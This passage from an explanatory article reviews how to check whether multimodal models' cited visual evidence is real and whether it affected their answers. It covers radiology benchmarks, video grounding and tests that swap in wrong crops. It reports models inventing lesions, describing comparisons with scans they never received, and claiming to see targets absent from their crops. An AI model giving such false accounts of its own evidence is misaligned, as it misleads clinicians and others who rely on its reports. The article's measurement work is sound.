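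The researchers also tested whether their reference boxes contain the evidence by masking all the targets and asking the questions again. o3's score fell from 54.8% to 33.8%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell from 54.1% to 33.1%. Always choosing option A would score 28.6%, so the boxes contain most of what these models need. Masking all the targets together also avoids duplicated evidence inside the boxes, but it can't show which target mattered.

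When the models were given the correct boxes as a hint, the TreeBench score of Gemini-2.5-Pro rose to 61.0% and that of o3 to 58.3%, so both still got around 40% of the questions wrong. In a similar experiment in *CiteVQA*, four Qwen models received only the pages with the evidence, and their answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points.

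## Medical images and video

Anyone can see whether a box on a photo of a shop contains a neon sign. But if a box on a chest X-ray is labelled "small pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), most people see a grey patch and can't tell whether the label fits. With video, the difficulty is finding the evidence. Anyone would recognise a customer walking into a shop, but someone checking an hour of security footage first has to find the two seconds when it happens.

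### What doctors found behind right answers

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step, each under its own heading. Nine physicians, one per specialty, graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with access to the journal's official explanation.

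GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the physicians did without looking anything up (77.8%). But the physicians found flaws in the justifications for 60 of its 169 right answers (35.5%). Flaws were most common in the image descriptions (27.2% of right answers), followed by the reasoning (12.4%) and the medical knowledge (8.9%).

Not all of these flaws are fabricated evidence. A description that missed a minor detail counted as "partially correct", and the 27.2% seems to include that grade. Physicians also disagreed about the descriptions. When a second physician graded the 34 internal medicine questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.47 for the image descriptions and 0.70 for the reasoning. (Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agree.)

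The number of flaws found also depends on who checks. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws (rank correlation 0.92). Each specialty had only one physician, so differences between specialties could explain some of this correlation. If the pattern is real, a model's justifications look better when a less accurate physician checks them.

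### Newer models

Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested newer models on the exam that Japanese radiologists take to qualify. For 94 questions from 2025, two radiologists rated the findings each model described, from 1 to 5, separately from the response as a whole. The table counts a description as poor if its average rating was 2.5 or lower:

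| Model | Right answers | Poor descriptions | Right answers with a poor description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | At least 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | At least 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | At least 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | At least 11 |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers, so even if all 19 came with poor descriptions, the other 15 poor descriptions must belong to right answers. That is a fifth of its right answers, and the true share may be higher. (GPT-5.1 got 73 of the same questions right with no images at all.)

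In 47 of the 109 poor descriptions, the model described a lesion that wasn't in the image. In another 37 it noticed the abnormality but described it badly, in 22 it missed it, and in three it ignored the images. One question showed a cyst on a patient's left ovary with a nodule in its wall. All four models chose the right diagnosis, but GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the right side, and neither it nor Claude mentioned the nodule. Miki and colleagues point out that some of the good ratings may reflect lucky guesses from the question's text.

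In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had radiologists score the reasoning behind answers to 198 image questions. Five models nearly always recognised the type of scan and the part of the body. They identified the abnormality less often, from 68% of the time for Yuanbao to 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 77%.

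Every model did better at locating the abnormality than at identifying it. GPT-5.2 got the location right in 178 replies and the abnormality right in 152, so at least 26 replies had the right location without the right finding. A checker that scored only the location would pass those replies.

Many real cases also involve several images. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from published teaching cases, with about eight images per case. Two experts checked 202 reasoning steps and found errors in 44, of which 34 involved misreading an image. When the researchers gave GPT-5 an expert's summary of the images, its accuracy rose from about 46% to 88%. When GPT-5 had to write its own descriptions first, its accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 points. The gain from expert summaries probably overstates how much of the problem is perception, since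 the experts knew the diagnosis and would have stressed whatever pointed to it.

### Reports with a box for each finding

In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports that are easier to check than a radiologist's usual few sentences of prose. Each sentence describes at most one finding, and if the finding has a definite location, one or more boxes after the sentence mark it on the image.

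They also built RadFact, which scores such a report against one by a radiologist:

1. A language model takes one sentence of the generated report and decides whether the radiologist's report implies it. It also lists the radiologist's sentences that support the decision.
2. If the sentence has boxes, RadFact compares them with the boxes of those supporting sentences. The boxes pass if at least half of their pixels fall inside the radiologist's.
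3. RadFact repeats this in the other direction, taking the radiologist's sentences one at a time, to find what the model left out.

Suppose a radiologist reports fluid around the left lung and a curved spine, each with a box, and adds that there is no collapsed lung and that the heart size is normal. A model writes five sentences:

| Model's sentence | In the radiologist's report? | Box |
|---|---|---|
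| There is fluid around the left lung | Yes | Right place |
| The spine is curved | Yes | Wrong place |
| There is a nodule in the right lung | No | Nothing to match |
| There is no collapsed lung | Yes | None needed |
| The heart size is normal | Yes | None needed |

*Logical precision* is the share of sentences that the radiologist's report supports, here 4/5 = 80%. *Grounding precision* is the share with correct boxes among supported sentences that have boxes, here 1/2 = 50%. *Spatial precision* is the share that are supported and have correct boxes among all sentences that have boxes, here 1/3 = 33%.

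MAIRA-2's results on two test sets were:

| | GR-Bench (US hospitals) | PadChest-GR (a Spanish hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | 74.1% | 56.0% |
| Grounding precision | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Spatial precision | 33.5% | 37.1% |

On GR-Bench, the radiologist's report supports 74% of the model's sentences overall, but only about 49% of those that mark a finding with a box on the X-ray. The second figure is spatial precision divided by grounding precision (33.5 / 68.8). Sentences without boxes, such as "no collapsed lung", raise the overall figure, so scoring the sentences with boxes separately is a better way to look for fabricated findings.

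The model's boxes also tend to be too big. On GR-Bench, they covered at least half of the radiologist's boxes for 91% of the findings that both reports described, but the radiologist's boxes covered at least half of the model's for only 69%. One likely cause is that most of the training reports with boxes came from a dataset whose annotators drew fewer, larger boxes.

RadFact doesn't use the X-ray, so if the model reports a real finding that the radiologist left out, RadFact counts it as an error. It also rejects sentences that are only partly right. When a radiologist reviewed 20 of the model's GR-Bench reports directly, 123 of the 135 sentences (91%) needed no change. This was a small test with one reviewer, and someone correcting a draft may be lenient, but the gap between 74% and 91% suggests that many of the sentences RadFact rejects don't contain fabricated evidence.

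### When experts disagree

A score like this treats the radiologist's report and boxes as the truth, but another radiologist might have drawn the boxes differently. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) measured this disagreement by having two radiologists independently draw boxes for each positive finding in 4,555 chest X-ray studies. Where both sets existed, the median IoU between them was 0.53. At the usual threshold of 0.5, nearly half of one radiologist's annotations would fail when scored against the other's.

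Some of the disagreement is about how to draw the boxes. For a pattern spread through the lungs, one radiologist may box each patch while another draws one box around the whole area. The researchers told the radiologists to draw nothing if a finding would fill more than half the image. 11.7% of positive findings have no boxes, so a missing box doesn't mean the finding is absent.

The researchers needed one official set of boxes per finding, so they chose it by fixed rules, such as preferring the more senior radiologist. In 436 cases the rules didn't settle the choice, so they picked at random. They published the other set too, so a checker can compare a model's box with both. Calling the box misplaced would be unfair if it matches either one.

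Disagreement about whether a finding exists is more serious, because the checker may have no fact to compare the claim with. The best label may then be "disputed", reported separately from "true" and "fabricated". Labeling every claim either "true" or "fabricated" makes a model's error rate depend on which expert checked the claims.

### "No sign of X"

A sentence such as "no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall) has no region to cite, and MAIRA-2 gives no box for it. To check the sentence, someone has to look everywhere a pneumothorax could be. The model could help by listing the areas to search, but a box around a normal lung wouldn't show that the model had examined that lung.

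A model can also get claims of absence right without using the image. PadChest-GR lists pneumothorax in only ten images. A model that wrote "no pneumothorax" for all 4,555 studies would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every patient who had one. Claims of absence therefore need testing on scans where the finding is present.

Normal scans test for the opposite error, which is reporting disease that isn't there. If experts agree that a scan is normal, any disease the model reports is fabricated, so nobody has to compare bounding boxes. *HalluCXR* (2026), which covers 15,408 outputs, reports that five of six leading models invented findings on normal chest X-rays. Models invented common findings too often and tended to miss rare ones.

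A claim of absence is hard to check against a written report because radiologists don't list everything they ruled out. Most PadChest-GR reports with any negative finding have just one, typically "no other significant findings". A judge model has to decide whether that phrase covers pneumothorax. If nothing in the report covers it, RadFact counts "no pneumothorax" as unsupported, even if it's true.

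A claim can also be true of the image but false of the patient. In a frontal X-ray, the diaphragm may obscure small amounts of fluid that are visible only from the side. "No fluid is visible in the frontal view" is then right, but "there is no fluid" is wrong. A checker that has only the frontal view can confirm the first claim but not the second.

### Comparisons with earlier scans

"The effusion has grown since the last scan" contains at least three claims: fluid was there before, fluid is there now, and there is more of it. Checking them takes both scans and some knowledge of how the hospital took the scans, because fluid can look different when the patient is lying down.

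If a model compares a scan with an earlier one it never received, the comparison is fabricated or, at best, copied from text in the prompt. Bannur and colleagues showed how training can produce such comparisons. They trained one version of their model without earlier scans, on reports that often mentioned them. It wrote comparisons in roughly 75% of reports, about as often as the radiologists did, even though it had no earlier scans. The version trained with earlier scans made far fewer comparisons when the researchers withheld those scans.

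Similarly, a model trained without side views still mentioned them in about 36% of its reports, compared with 5% for a model trained with them.

A layperson can catch errors like these by listing the files the model received. The same check can catch a wrong image count, as when GPT-4V counted three CT images in a quiz question that had two. Checking left and right is slightly harder because chest X-rays normally show the patient's left side on the viewer's right.

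Datasets can have this gap as well. In PadChest-GR, 629 findings have a label such as "stable" or "worsening", but the dataset contains no earlier scan for 323 of them. The label gives a checker the radiologist's conclusion, but the checker can't verify the change. RadFact also gives a model little reason to attempt comparisons. "There is consolidation in the left lung" passes if the radiologist wrote that the consolidation persists, but "the consolidation persists" fails if the radiologist wrote only that it's there.

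### Citing a moment in a video

When a model cites a span of time, IoU measures overlap in seconds instead of pixels. Suppose a customer enters a shop between 12:04 and 12:10 (minutes and seconds) in a video, and the model cites 12:07 to 12:13. The spans share 3 seconds and together cover 9, so the temporal IoU is 3/9 ≈ 0.33.

Another measure is *intersection over prediction* (IoP), the share of the cited span that lies inside the right moment. Here it's 3/6 = 0.5. The two measures can differ widely:

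| Cited span | Temporal IoU | IoP |
|---|---|---|
| 12:07–12:13 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 12:05–12:06 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 12:00–12:20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A one-second clip of the customer in the doorway has a perfect IoP and may be all a viewer needs. The 20-second clip shows the whole event but scores poorly on both measures.

NExT-GQA, a benchmark from 2024, uses IoP. It counts a reply only if the answer is right and the IoP is at least 0.5, according to *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026). Its test videos average 39.5 seconds and the relevant moments 6.7 seconds, according to *DiffGround* (2026). A model that cited a random instant would therefore hit the right moment about 6.7 / 39.5 = 17% of the time. If it also answered 75% of the questions correctly, its combined score would be about 13%.

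*Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports that its 7-billion-parameter system both answered correctly and cited the right moment in the video for 32.1% of questions. A version built on a different model answered 75.6% correctly when the cited moment wasn't scored. If the first version answers about as well, it cites the right moment for fewer than half of its correct answers.

These clips are short, but in a longer video an event can fall between the frames the model receives. The system in *What You Ask is What You Ground* takes 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. In a 39.5-second clip that's one frame every 1.2 seconds, so a 6.7-second event appears in five or six of them. In an hour-long video it would be one frame every 112 seconds, and a two-second event would have less than a 2% chance of appearing in any of them. A model could then correctly say that a customer came in, and cite the right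 moment, without having received any frame of it, so the checker needs the list of frames as well as the video.

A time span also doesn't show *where* in the picture to look. V-STaR, a 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, tests whether models can give both the time and the place. *SER* (2026), a paper on training a video model with rewards for correct evidence, describes V-STaR's two sequences of questions. The first covers what happened, then when, then where, and the second puts where before when. Running both shows whether an error about the time leads to an error about the place, or the reverse. V-STaR scores the answer by accuracy, the time by temporal IoU and the place by the overlap of bounding boxes.

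*VISD* (2026) notes that V-STaR also combines the three into overall scores. The separate scores are more useful for finding fabricated evidence. In a plain average, a model that answered every question correctly but scored zero on its citations would get 33%, the same as a model that scored 33% on all three.

Claims of absence are especially laborious to check in video. Verifying "nobody came in" for an hour-long recording requires reviewing the whole hour, because the claim is false if someone enters at any second.

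### Who should do the checking

Experts are the best checkers of medical images, but also the most expensive. PadChest-GR used 14 radiologists, and two of them reviewed each of its 7,037 positive findings, which took about 14,000 readings for the bounding boxes alone.

A judge model can do much of the checking if it has an expert's report to compare with. RadFact's judge was right about 92% of the time when deciding whether a report implied a sentence. But this only works for benchmarks and old cases, because a new patient's scan has no report yet.

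Without a report, the judge has to read the scan itself. In Yao and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with the two experts (kappas of 0.70 and 0.84) nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.82), but the comparison covered only 202 steps. In Liu and colleagues' study, even the best model failed to identify the abnormality in 12% of image questions, so a similar model used as a judge will probably accept some fabricated findings and reject some real ones.

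Specialised detectors need little compute and can be accurate within a narrow range. However, Bannur and colleagues point out that tools for locating a described finding typically assume that it's there. Given "nodule in the right lung", such a tool may draw a box on a healthy lung. It can check the location of a finding confirmed by other means, but it's a poor test of whether the finding exists.

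For medical images, it makes sense to start with checks that need no medical knowledge, such as whether a cited earlier scan was in the input. A detector trained to reject absent findings can then check claims about common findings, and a judge model can check the rest. Radiologists should review the cases where these checks disagree, any claim that would change the patient's treatment, and a random sample of the claims that passed.

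For everyday video, the detector mainly saves time. At one frame per second, an hour of footage is 3,600 frames. A detector that wrongly reports a customer in 1% of empty frames would flag about 36 of them, along with the two or so that show the customer coming in. A person can check those 38 frames in a few minutes without any training.

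## Testing whether the cited evidence affected the answer

Even if the lights in the shop photo are on, a model that answers "open, because the lights are on" may have guessed "open" from the question and then found something in the photo to match. Checking that the lights are on and that this supports the answer can't show whether the lights affected it.

To find out whether they did, we can change the lights:

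1. Ask the question and keep the whole reply, including the evidence it cites.
2. Alter the cited evidence, for example by editing the photo so that the lights are off. Keep the question, the settings and the rest of the photo the same.
3. As a control, make a similar edit to an unrelated region of the same size, such as a patch of pavement.
4. Ask again with each version several times, and compare the answers.

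If editing the lights changes the answer for 30 of 100 photos and editing the pavement changes it for 8, only about 22 of the 30 changes are due to what the lights showed.

A control can greatly change the estimated effect of the cited evidence. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied DeepEyes, an open model that zooms in on parts of a photo as it reasons. They measured the probability it gave the right option minus the probability it gave the most likely wrong one. This lead grew by 0.41 on average after the model received the crop it had asked for. But it also grew by 0.36 after a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the photo, so only 0.05 can be attributed to the content of the crop.

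The result also depends on how we edit the image. If we cover the lamp with a grey box, a model that relied on it may still guess "open". Switching the lamp off gives the model a reason to answer "closed", so it's a more sensitive test. It's also harder to do convincingly, because lamplight falls on the floor and the window too. If the photo also shows a customer, "open" remains a sensible answer with the lamp off, so we have to edit the lamp and the customer separately and together.

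### Wrong crops and wrong words

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues intervened on the reasoning of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on images. They used V\* Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large photos, where zooming should help.

In one test, the researchers replaced the model's crop with a crop from the wrong place. They randomly moved and resized the original box, keeping the IoU between the old and new boxes below a threshold such as 0.1. In the other test, GPT-4o inserted one mistake into the model's written reasoning. It chose a wrong option from the question and changed every mention to match, so a green cart might become a black one. The model then gave its final answer from the altered trace.

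With A = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two effects are

textual effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

visual effect = E[A | T, do(V)] − E[A | T, V],

where T is the text, V the crops, "do" marks the part that the researchers altered, and E is the average over questions. Each effect is therefore a change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, nothing altered | Wrong crops | Text errors |
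|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | −1.05 (p = 0.69) | −13.09 (p = 0.0001) |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4% | −1.64 (p = 0.38) | −8.20 (p = 0.0001) |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which is for paired results, such as the same model answering the same question twice. The test uses only the questions that the model got right one time and wrong the other. If the alteration has no effect on accuracy, these answers should go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

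For DeepEyes, 1.05 points is 2 of the 191 questions. The exact p-value of 0.6875 is consistent only with four answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 44 times in 64, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This result doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Even if every changed answer went from right to wrong, six would be needed for p < 0.05, so the test could easily miss a drop of 2 or 3 points. But other versions of the experiment gave similar results. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the annotated object inside them, changed accuracy on V\* Bench by at most 1.1 points. Wrong crops also lowered both models' accuracy by less than a point on HR-Bench, a set of questions about even larger images.

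Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces and rely on the text. But the comparison is uneven, because the inserted mistake supports a particular wrong answer, while a crop of the wrong place usually supports no answer. A crop showing the cart in the wrong colour would be a fairer comparison. The text also didn't fully determine the answers. Even with a wrong option written into its reasoning, DeepEyes answered about 76% of the questions correctly, so something else, most likely the photo, must have outweighed the mistake.

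The definition of the visual effect also keeps the text fixed. If that text includes anything the model wrote after receiving the original crop, such as "the cart is green", the crop can still influence the answer through those words.

### What the original crops contained

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the crops that the models had chosen. A crop has *relevance* if it supports the model's answer. It has *sufficiency* if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crop and its position alone. (A reply with several crops gets one judgement for all of them.) The V\* Bench scores, in percent, were:

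| Model and questions | Relevance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, all | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| DeepEyes, attributes such as colour | 75.7 | 85.4 |
| DeepEyes, spatial relations | 10.4 | 19.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, all | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, attributes such as colour | 35.1 | 45.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, spatial relations | 12.5 | 34.7 |

DeepEyes' crops cover less than 1% of the photo on average, so they seldom include both of the objects in a spatial question. Pixel-Reasoner's cover about 10% but often contain a lot that has nothing to do with the question. (People who judged the same crops were kinder to Pixel-Reasoner and put its relevance at 37%.)

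Both scores help interpret the wrong-crop test, although neither can show that a model used a crop. Only about a quarter of Pixel-Reasoner's crops supported its answer. For most of the rest, the researchers replaced one unhelpful crop with another, so we'd expect few answers to change.

This explanation works less well for DeepEyes. About three quarters of its crops on attribute questions were relevant, yet wrong crops lowered its accuracy on those questions by only 0.87 percentage points, or one question out of 115.

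### The full photo is still there

A more serious problem is that a wrong crop doesn't remove the evidence. The model still has the original photo and may be able to read the cart's colour from that, so its answer may not change even if it examines every crop carefully. The same problem arises when a figure appears twice in a document and only one copy is replaced. The null result may therefore mean that the evidence was redundant rather than ignored.

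The full photo often contains the evidence a model needs, even when the model answers correctly only after receiving a crop. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, collected questions that three open models got wrong from the full photo but right once they also received a sharp crop of the target. The researchers then replaced the sharp crop with an enlargement of the pixels the model had already received, which added no new detail. Even when the first photo had been shrunk to a seventeenth of its pixels, the enlargement fixed 47–73% of the failures, compared with 1–3% for an enlargement of a random region. The evidence was usually in the photo, but the model couldn't read it at that size.

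Wang and colleagues ran a wider version of the wrong-crop test, replacing every crop with a random one while the model was still reasoning, so that it could react. The table gives accuracy on V\* Bench:

| Model | No zooming | Own crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

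All four models can answer more than 80% of the questions without zooming, so the zoomed crops are often redundant. But redundancy doesn't guarantee that changing the crops will have no effect, because random crops sharply reduced the accuracy of Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B. These two models often detected that a crop didn't show the requested content and tried again, and Mini-o3 reached its zoom limit in 85% of runs. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

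A large loss from bad crops can therefore exaggerate how much good crops help a model. Mini-o3, for example, lost 64 points from bad crops but gained only 5.5 from good ones.

The researchers also tested single crops, holding everything before them fixed. They call a model *saturated* if its lead for the right option is already above 0.95 before the crop arrives. Qwen3-VL-8B was saturated for 64% of its crops, and for those, real and random crops had almost the same effect. For the others, the real crop raised the lead by 0.55 more than a random one did. When a wrong crop has little effect on this model, the reason is probably usually that the model was already saturated. DeepEyes was saturated for only 37% of its crops, and even when it wasn't, the real crop raised the lead by only 0.10 more than a random one, so saturation alone doesn't seem to explain why replacing the crop has so little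 effect.

What a model writes after a wrong crop is also informative. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced each model's first crop with one that either contained the target or missed it, then checked whether the model claimed to see the target:

| Model | Claims to see it when it's there | Claims to see it when it isn't |
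|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% |

DeepEyes makes the same claim whatever the crop shows. A model that had found the cart in the full photo could still report that the crop doesn't contain it, so the crop being redundant doesn't justify a false claim about what it shows. Liu and colleagues were probably right that DeepEyes disregards the crop, although their experiment couldn't establish this. Pixel-Reasoner's claims depend on the crop to some extent. CodeV rarely reports a target that isn't in the crop, but it usually reports that the target is missing when it's there, so it would score very well on a test that used only crops without the target.

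### Editing the evidence everywhere

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, separate whether a model needed a crop from whether it used it. Let U be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They compute

D = U(real crop) − U(answering at once)

E = U(real crop) − average U(random crops).

A positive D means that zooming in helped, and a positive E means that the content of the crop mattered. Suppose a model gives "open" a probability of 0.9 before it zooms in on the lamp, 0.9 afterwards, and 0.6 after a random crop. Then D = 0 and E = 0.3, so the content of the crop mattered even though zooming in didn't help. Averaged over three benchmarks, 47–84% of the crops that released models requested failed at least one of the two tests.

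If the random crop also leaves the probability at 0.9, D and E are both zero. The model may not have used the lamp, or it may have already detected the lamp in the full photo. To tell these cases apart, we have to edit the full photo as well as the crop.

Take a shop photo in which a lit lamp is the only evidence that the shop is open, and a model that zooms in on the lamp. The lamp can be on or off in each of the two views, which gives four versions of the input. The last four columns show what different models would answer:

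| Full photo | Crop | Ignores the lamp | Accepts a lit lamp in either view | Uses only the full photo | Uses only the crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| On | Off | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Off | On | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Off | Off | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The wrong-crop test compares only the first two rows, where three of the four models behave identically. In the last row, only the model that ignores the lamp still answers "open". The third row then distinguishes a model that accepts either view from one that uses only the full photo.

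The control is to edit a patch of pavement in both views. All four models should still answer "open". A model that answers "closed" is reacting to the editing itself or to something else about the patch.

Some details can spoil the experiment:

- The model has to write its reasoning afresh for each version. If the old text stays in, "the lights are on" will carry the evidence into the last row.
- The crop has to come from the same place each time. Otherwise, the model may zoom in on something else when the photo changes.
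- The edit has to remove every trace of the lamplight, including reflections in the window.
- The two middle rows contain contradictory images, which a model may notice. Covering the lamp in one view avoids the contradiction but makes the test less sensitive.

The first and last rows plus the control are enough to test whether "because the lights are on" is a real reason for the answer. The claim is about the lights in the photo, so it doesn't matter which view the model got them from.

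Zhao and colleagues use this principle to make pairs of training images rather than to test existing models. They hide the region around the target with noise or a patch from elsewhere in the photo, and keep the result only if a model judges that the question can no longer be answered. They then make the same edit to a region that doesn't overlap the evidence, and keep that version only if the original answer still holds. *Choosing What to Observe* (2026) instead hides values in the overview image with a grey patch but leaves the crops intact. The overview then looks the same whatever the values are, so the model can get them only from the crops.

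### Images made during reasoning

Some models also mark up the image as they go, by drawing a line on a diagram or a ring around an object. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether these intermediate images affect the answer. They assembled 1,200 problems in 12 categories, from geometry to robot manipulation. To exclude problems that don't need the picture, they gave a model a detailed caption instead of the image and dropped every problem it solved in at least three of five attempts.

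Four models worked on all the problems in four ways. They reasoned in text only, planned drawings that nobody carried out, received their drawings as requested, or received drawings in which an image editor had falsified something relevant to the problem. The researchers didn't tell the models about the falsification. The last column shows how often the answer differed between correct and falsified drawings:

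| Model | Text only | Planned only | Correct drawings | Falsified drawings | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

Correct drawings helped the four models little or not at all, and GPT-5.5 scored 5.6 points lower with them than without. But falsifying the drawings lowered accuracy further for all four. Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish *usefulness* from *dependence*, since a model can depend on an image that doesn't help it.

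The dependence is clearest in problems about 3D scenes, where falsified drawings lowered accuracy by 5 points for GPT-5.5 and by 13 to 19.5 points for the other models. In 2D problems such as geometry, the average effect was close to zero. The difference could arise because the original image stays in the input here too, and a diagram already shows most of what a drawing would add.

The shares of changed answers are harder to interpret. Models can give different answers to the same problem on different runs, especially when they get more than half of the problems wrong. The researchers could have used their software to falsify an unrelated part of the image and measure how many answers change anyway, but they didn't run this control.

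People inspected 120 of the falsifications and found that only 68 met all the criteria, which included looking plausible and changing something relevant. On those 68, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.8%, a larger drop than in the full set but a difference of only six problems.

*See2Think* also shows how far we can trust the trace to reveal whether a model used its drawing. A judge model scored whether each model's later reasoning used the drawing. In 3D problems, falsified drawings lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the reasoning appeared to ignore the drawing and by 15.5 points when it clearly appeared to use it. This pattern did not hold in real-world scenes, where reasoning that appeared to use the drawing went with slightly better accuracy when the drawing was false.

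### False descriptions and right answers

The words in a trace can affect the answer even if they describe something that isn't in the image. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE*, studied this by adding captions to a model's input. They generated several captions per image with the same prompt and settings, and had three detectors vote on whether each was faithful or hallucinated. They then gave a model the image together with one caption of either kind. The table shows accuracy with a faithful caption, followed by accuracy with a hallucinated one:

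| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos (GQA) | 71.4 → 74.2 | 62.0 → 61.0 | 75.2 → 75.7 | 69.9 → 67.9 |
| Robot grasps (Dex-Net) | 53.3 → 55.8 | 50.3 → 50.7 | 49.9 → 51.2 | 51.5 → 54.1 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 63.9 → 75.6 | 54.2 → 61.0 | 67.2 → 67.9 | 58.7 → 75.6 |
| Tomato leaves (PlantVillage) | 62.7 → 77.4 | 55.3 → 72.5 | 62.7 → 71.0 | 67.8 → 77.7 |

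Hallucinated captions did better than faithful ones in 14 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. In one skin lesion case, the faithful caption described an irregular border, and the model wrongly diagnosed cancer. The hallucinated caption mentioned blood vessels that weren't visible, which led the model to correctly diagnose a harmless growth.

To test whether the false details mattered, He and colleagues took questions that a model got right only with the hallucinated caption, and masked the hallucinated words that its reasoning relied on. Accuracy on these questions, which was nearly 100% before masking because of how they were chosen, dropped to 70% for tomato leaves, 38% for skin lesions and 36% for robot grasps. Some drop was likely anyway, because the selection favours lucky answers. Masking an equal number of accurate words would have shown how large a drop to expect.

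We can't conclude from this that false evidence generally helps. The main tables compare the two kinds of caption with each other, not with the image alone, so the faithful captions may have lowered accuracy. The researchers also count unverifiable statements as hallucinations. A caption that guesses "late blight" for a spotted leaf may fail the detectors' vote but still be correct, and so give the model the answer. The effect also varies across models. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, hallucinated captions lowered accuracy by 6 points for the smallest model, raised it by 9 for the middle one and lowered it by 5 for the largest.

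The masking result still matters for anyone who tests evidence by editing a model's words. If deleting "a neon OPEN sign hangs in the window" from a reasoning trace changes the answer to "closed", the sentence affected the answer, but we also have to check that the sign is in the input before concluding that the model used it.

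## How often the checker itself is wrong

A person, a program or a judge model can each be wrong about whether a shop window has a neon sign. How much such mistakes matter depends on how common fabricated claims are. Suppose a model makes 1,000 perception claims, 80 of them false, and the checker is right 90% of the time about both true and false claims:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
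| False claims | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| True claims | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| All claims | 164 | 836 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 164 of the 1,000 claims, and 92 of those flags (56%) are wrong. The measured rate of fabricated evidence is therefore 16.4%, about twice the real 8%. If half of the claims were false, the same checker would flag 450 false claims and 50 true ones. Only 10% of its flags would be wrong, and the measured rate would match the real rate of 50%.

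The claims that pass are much more trustworthy, since only 8 of the 836 (about 1%) are false. A checker can therefore be a good filter and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often a model fabricates evidence.

### Recovering the true rate

If we know the checker's error rates, we can correct the estimate. Let s be the share of false claims that it flags and c the share of true claims that it passes. If the true rate of false claims is f, the measured rate is

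m = f s + (1 − f)(1 − c),

and solving for f gives

f = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

In the example, that gives (0.164 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.064 / 0.8 = 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

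The correction divides by s + c − 1, so it becomes unstable when the checker is barely better than chance and this value is close to zero. For GPT-4o in Guo and colleagues' test of object descriptions, the value is 0.31 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.25, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of four points in the corrected rate.

Estimating s and c also takes human labels. Suppose people label another 250 claims chosen at random, of which about 20 turn out to be false. These labels can be used in several ways, with these approximate 95% intervals if the claims are independent:

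| Method | Estimated rate of false claims |
|---|---|
| Correct the checker's rate with the formula | 8% ± 5.5 points |
| Ignore the checker and use the 250 labels | 8% ± 3.4 points |
| Combine the two | 8% ± 2.9 points |

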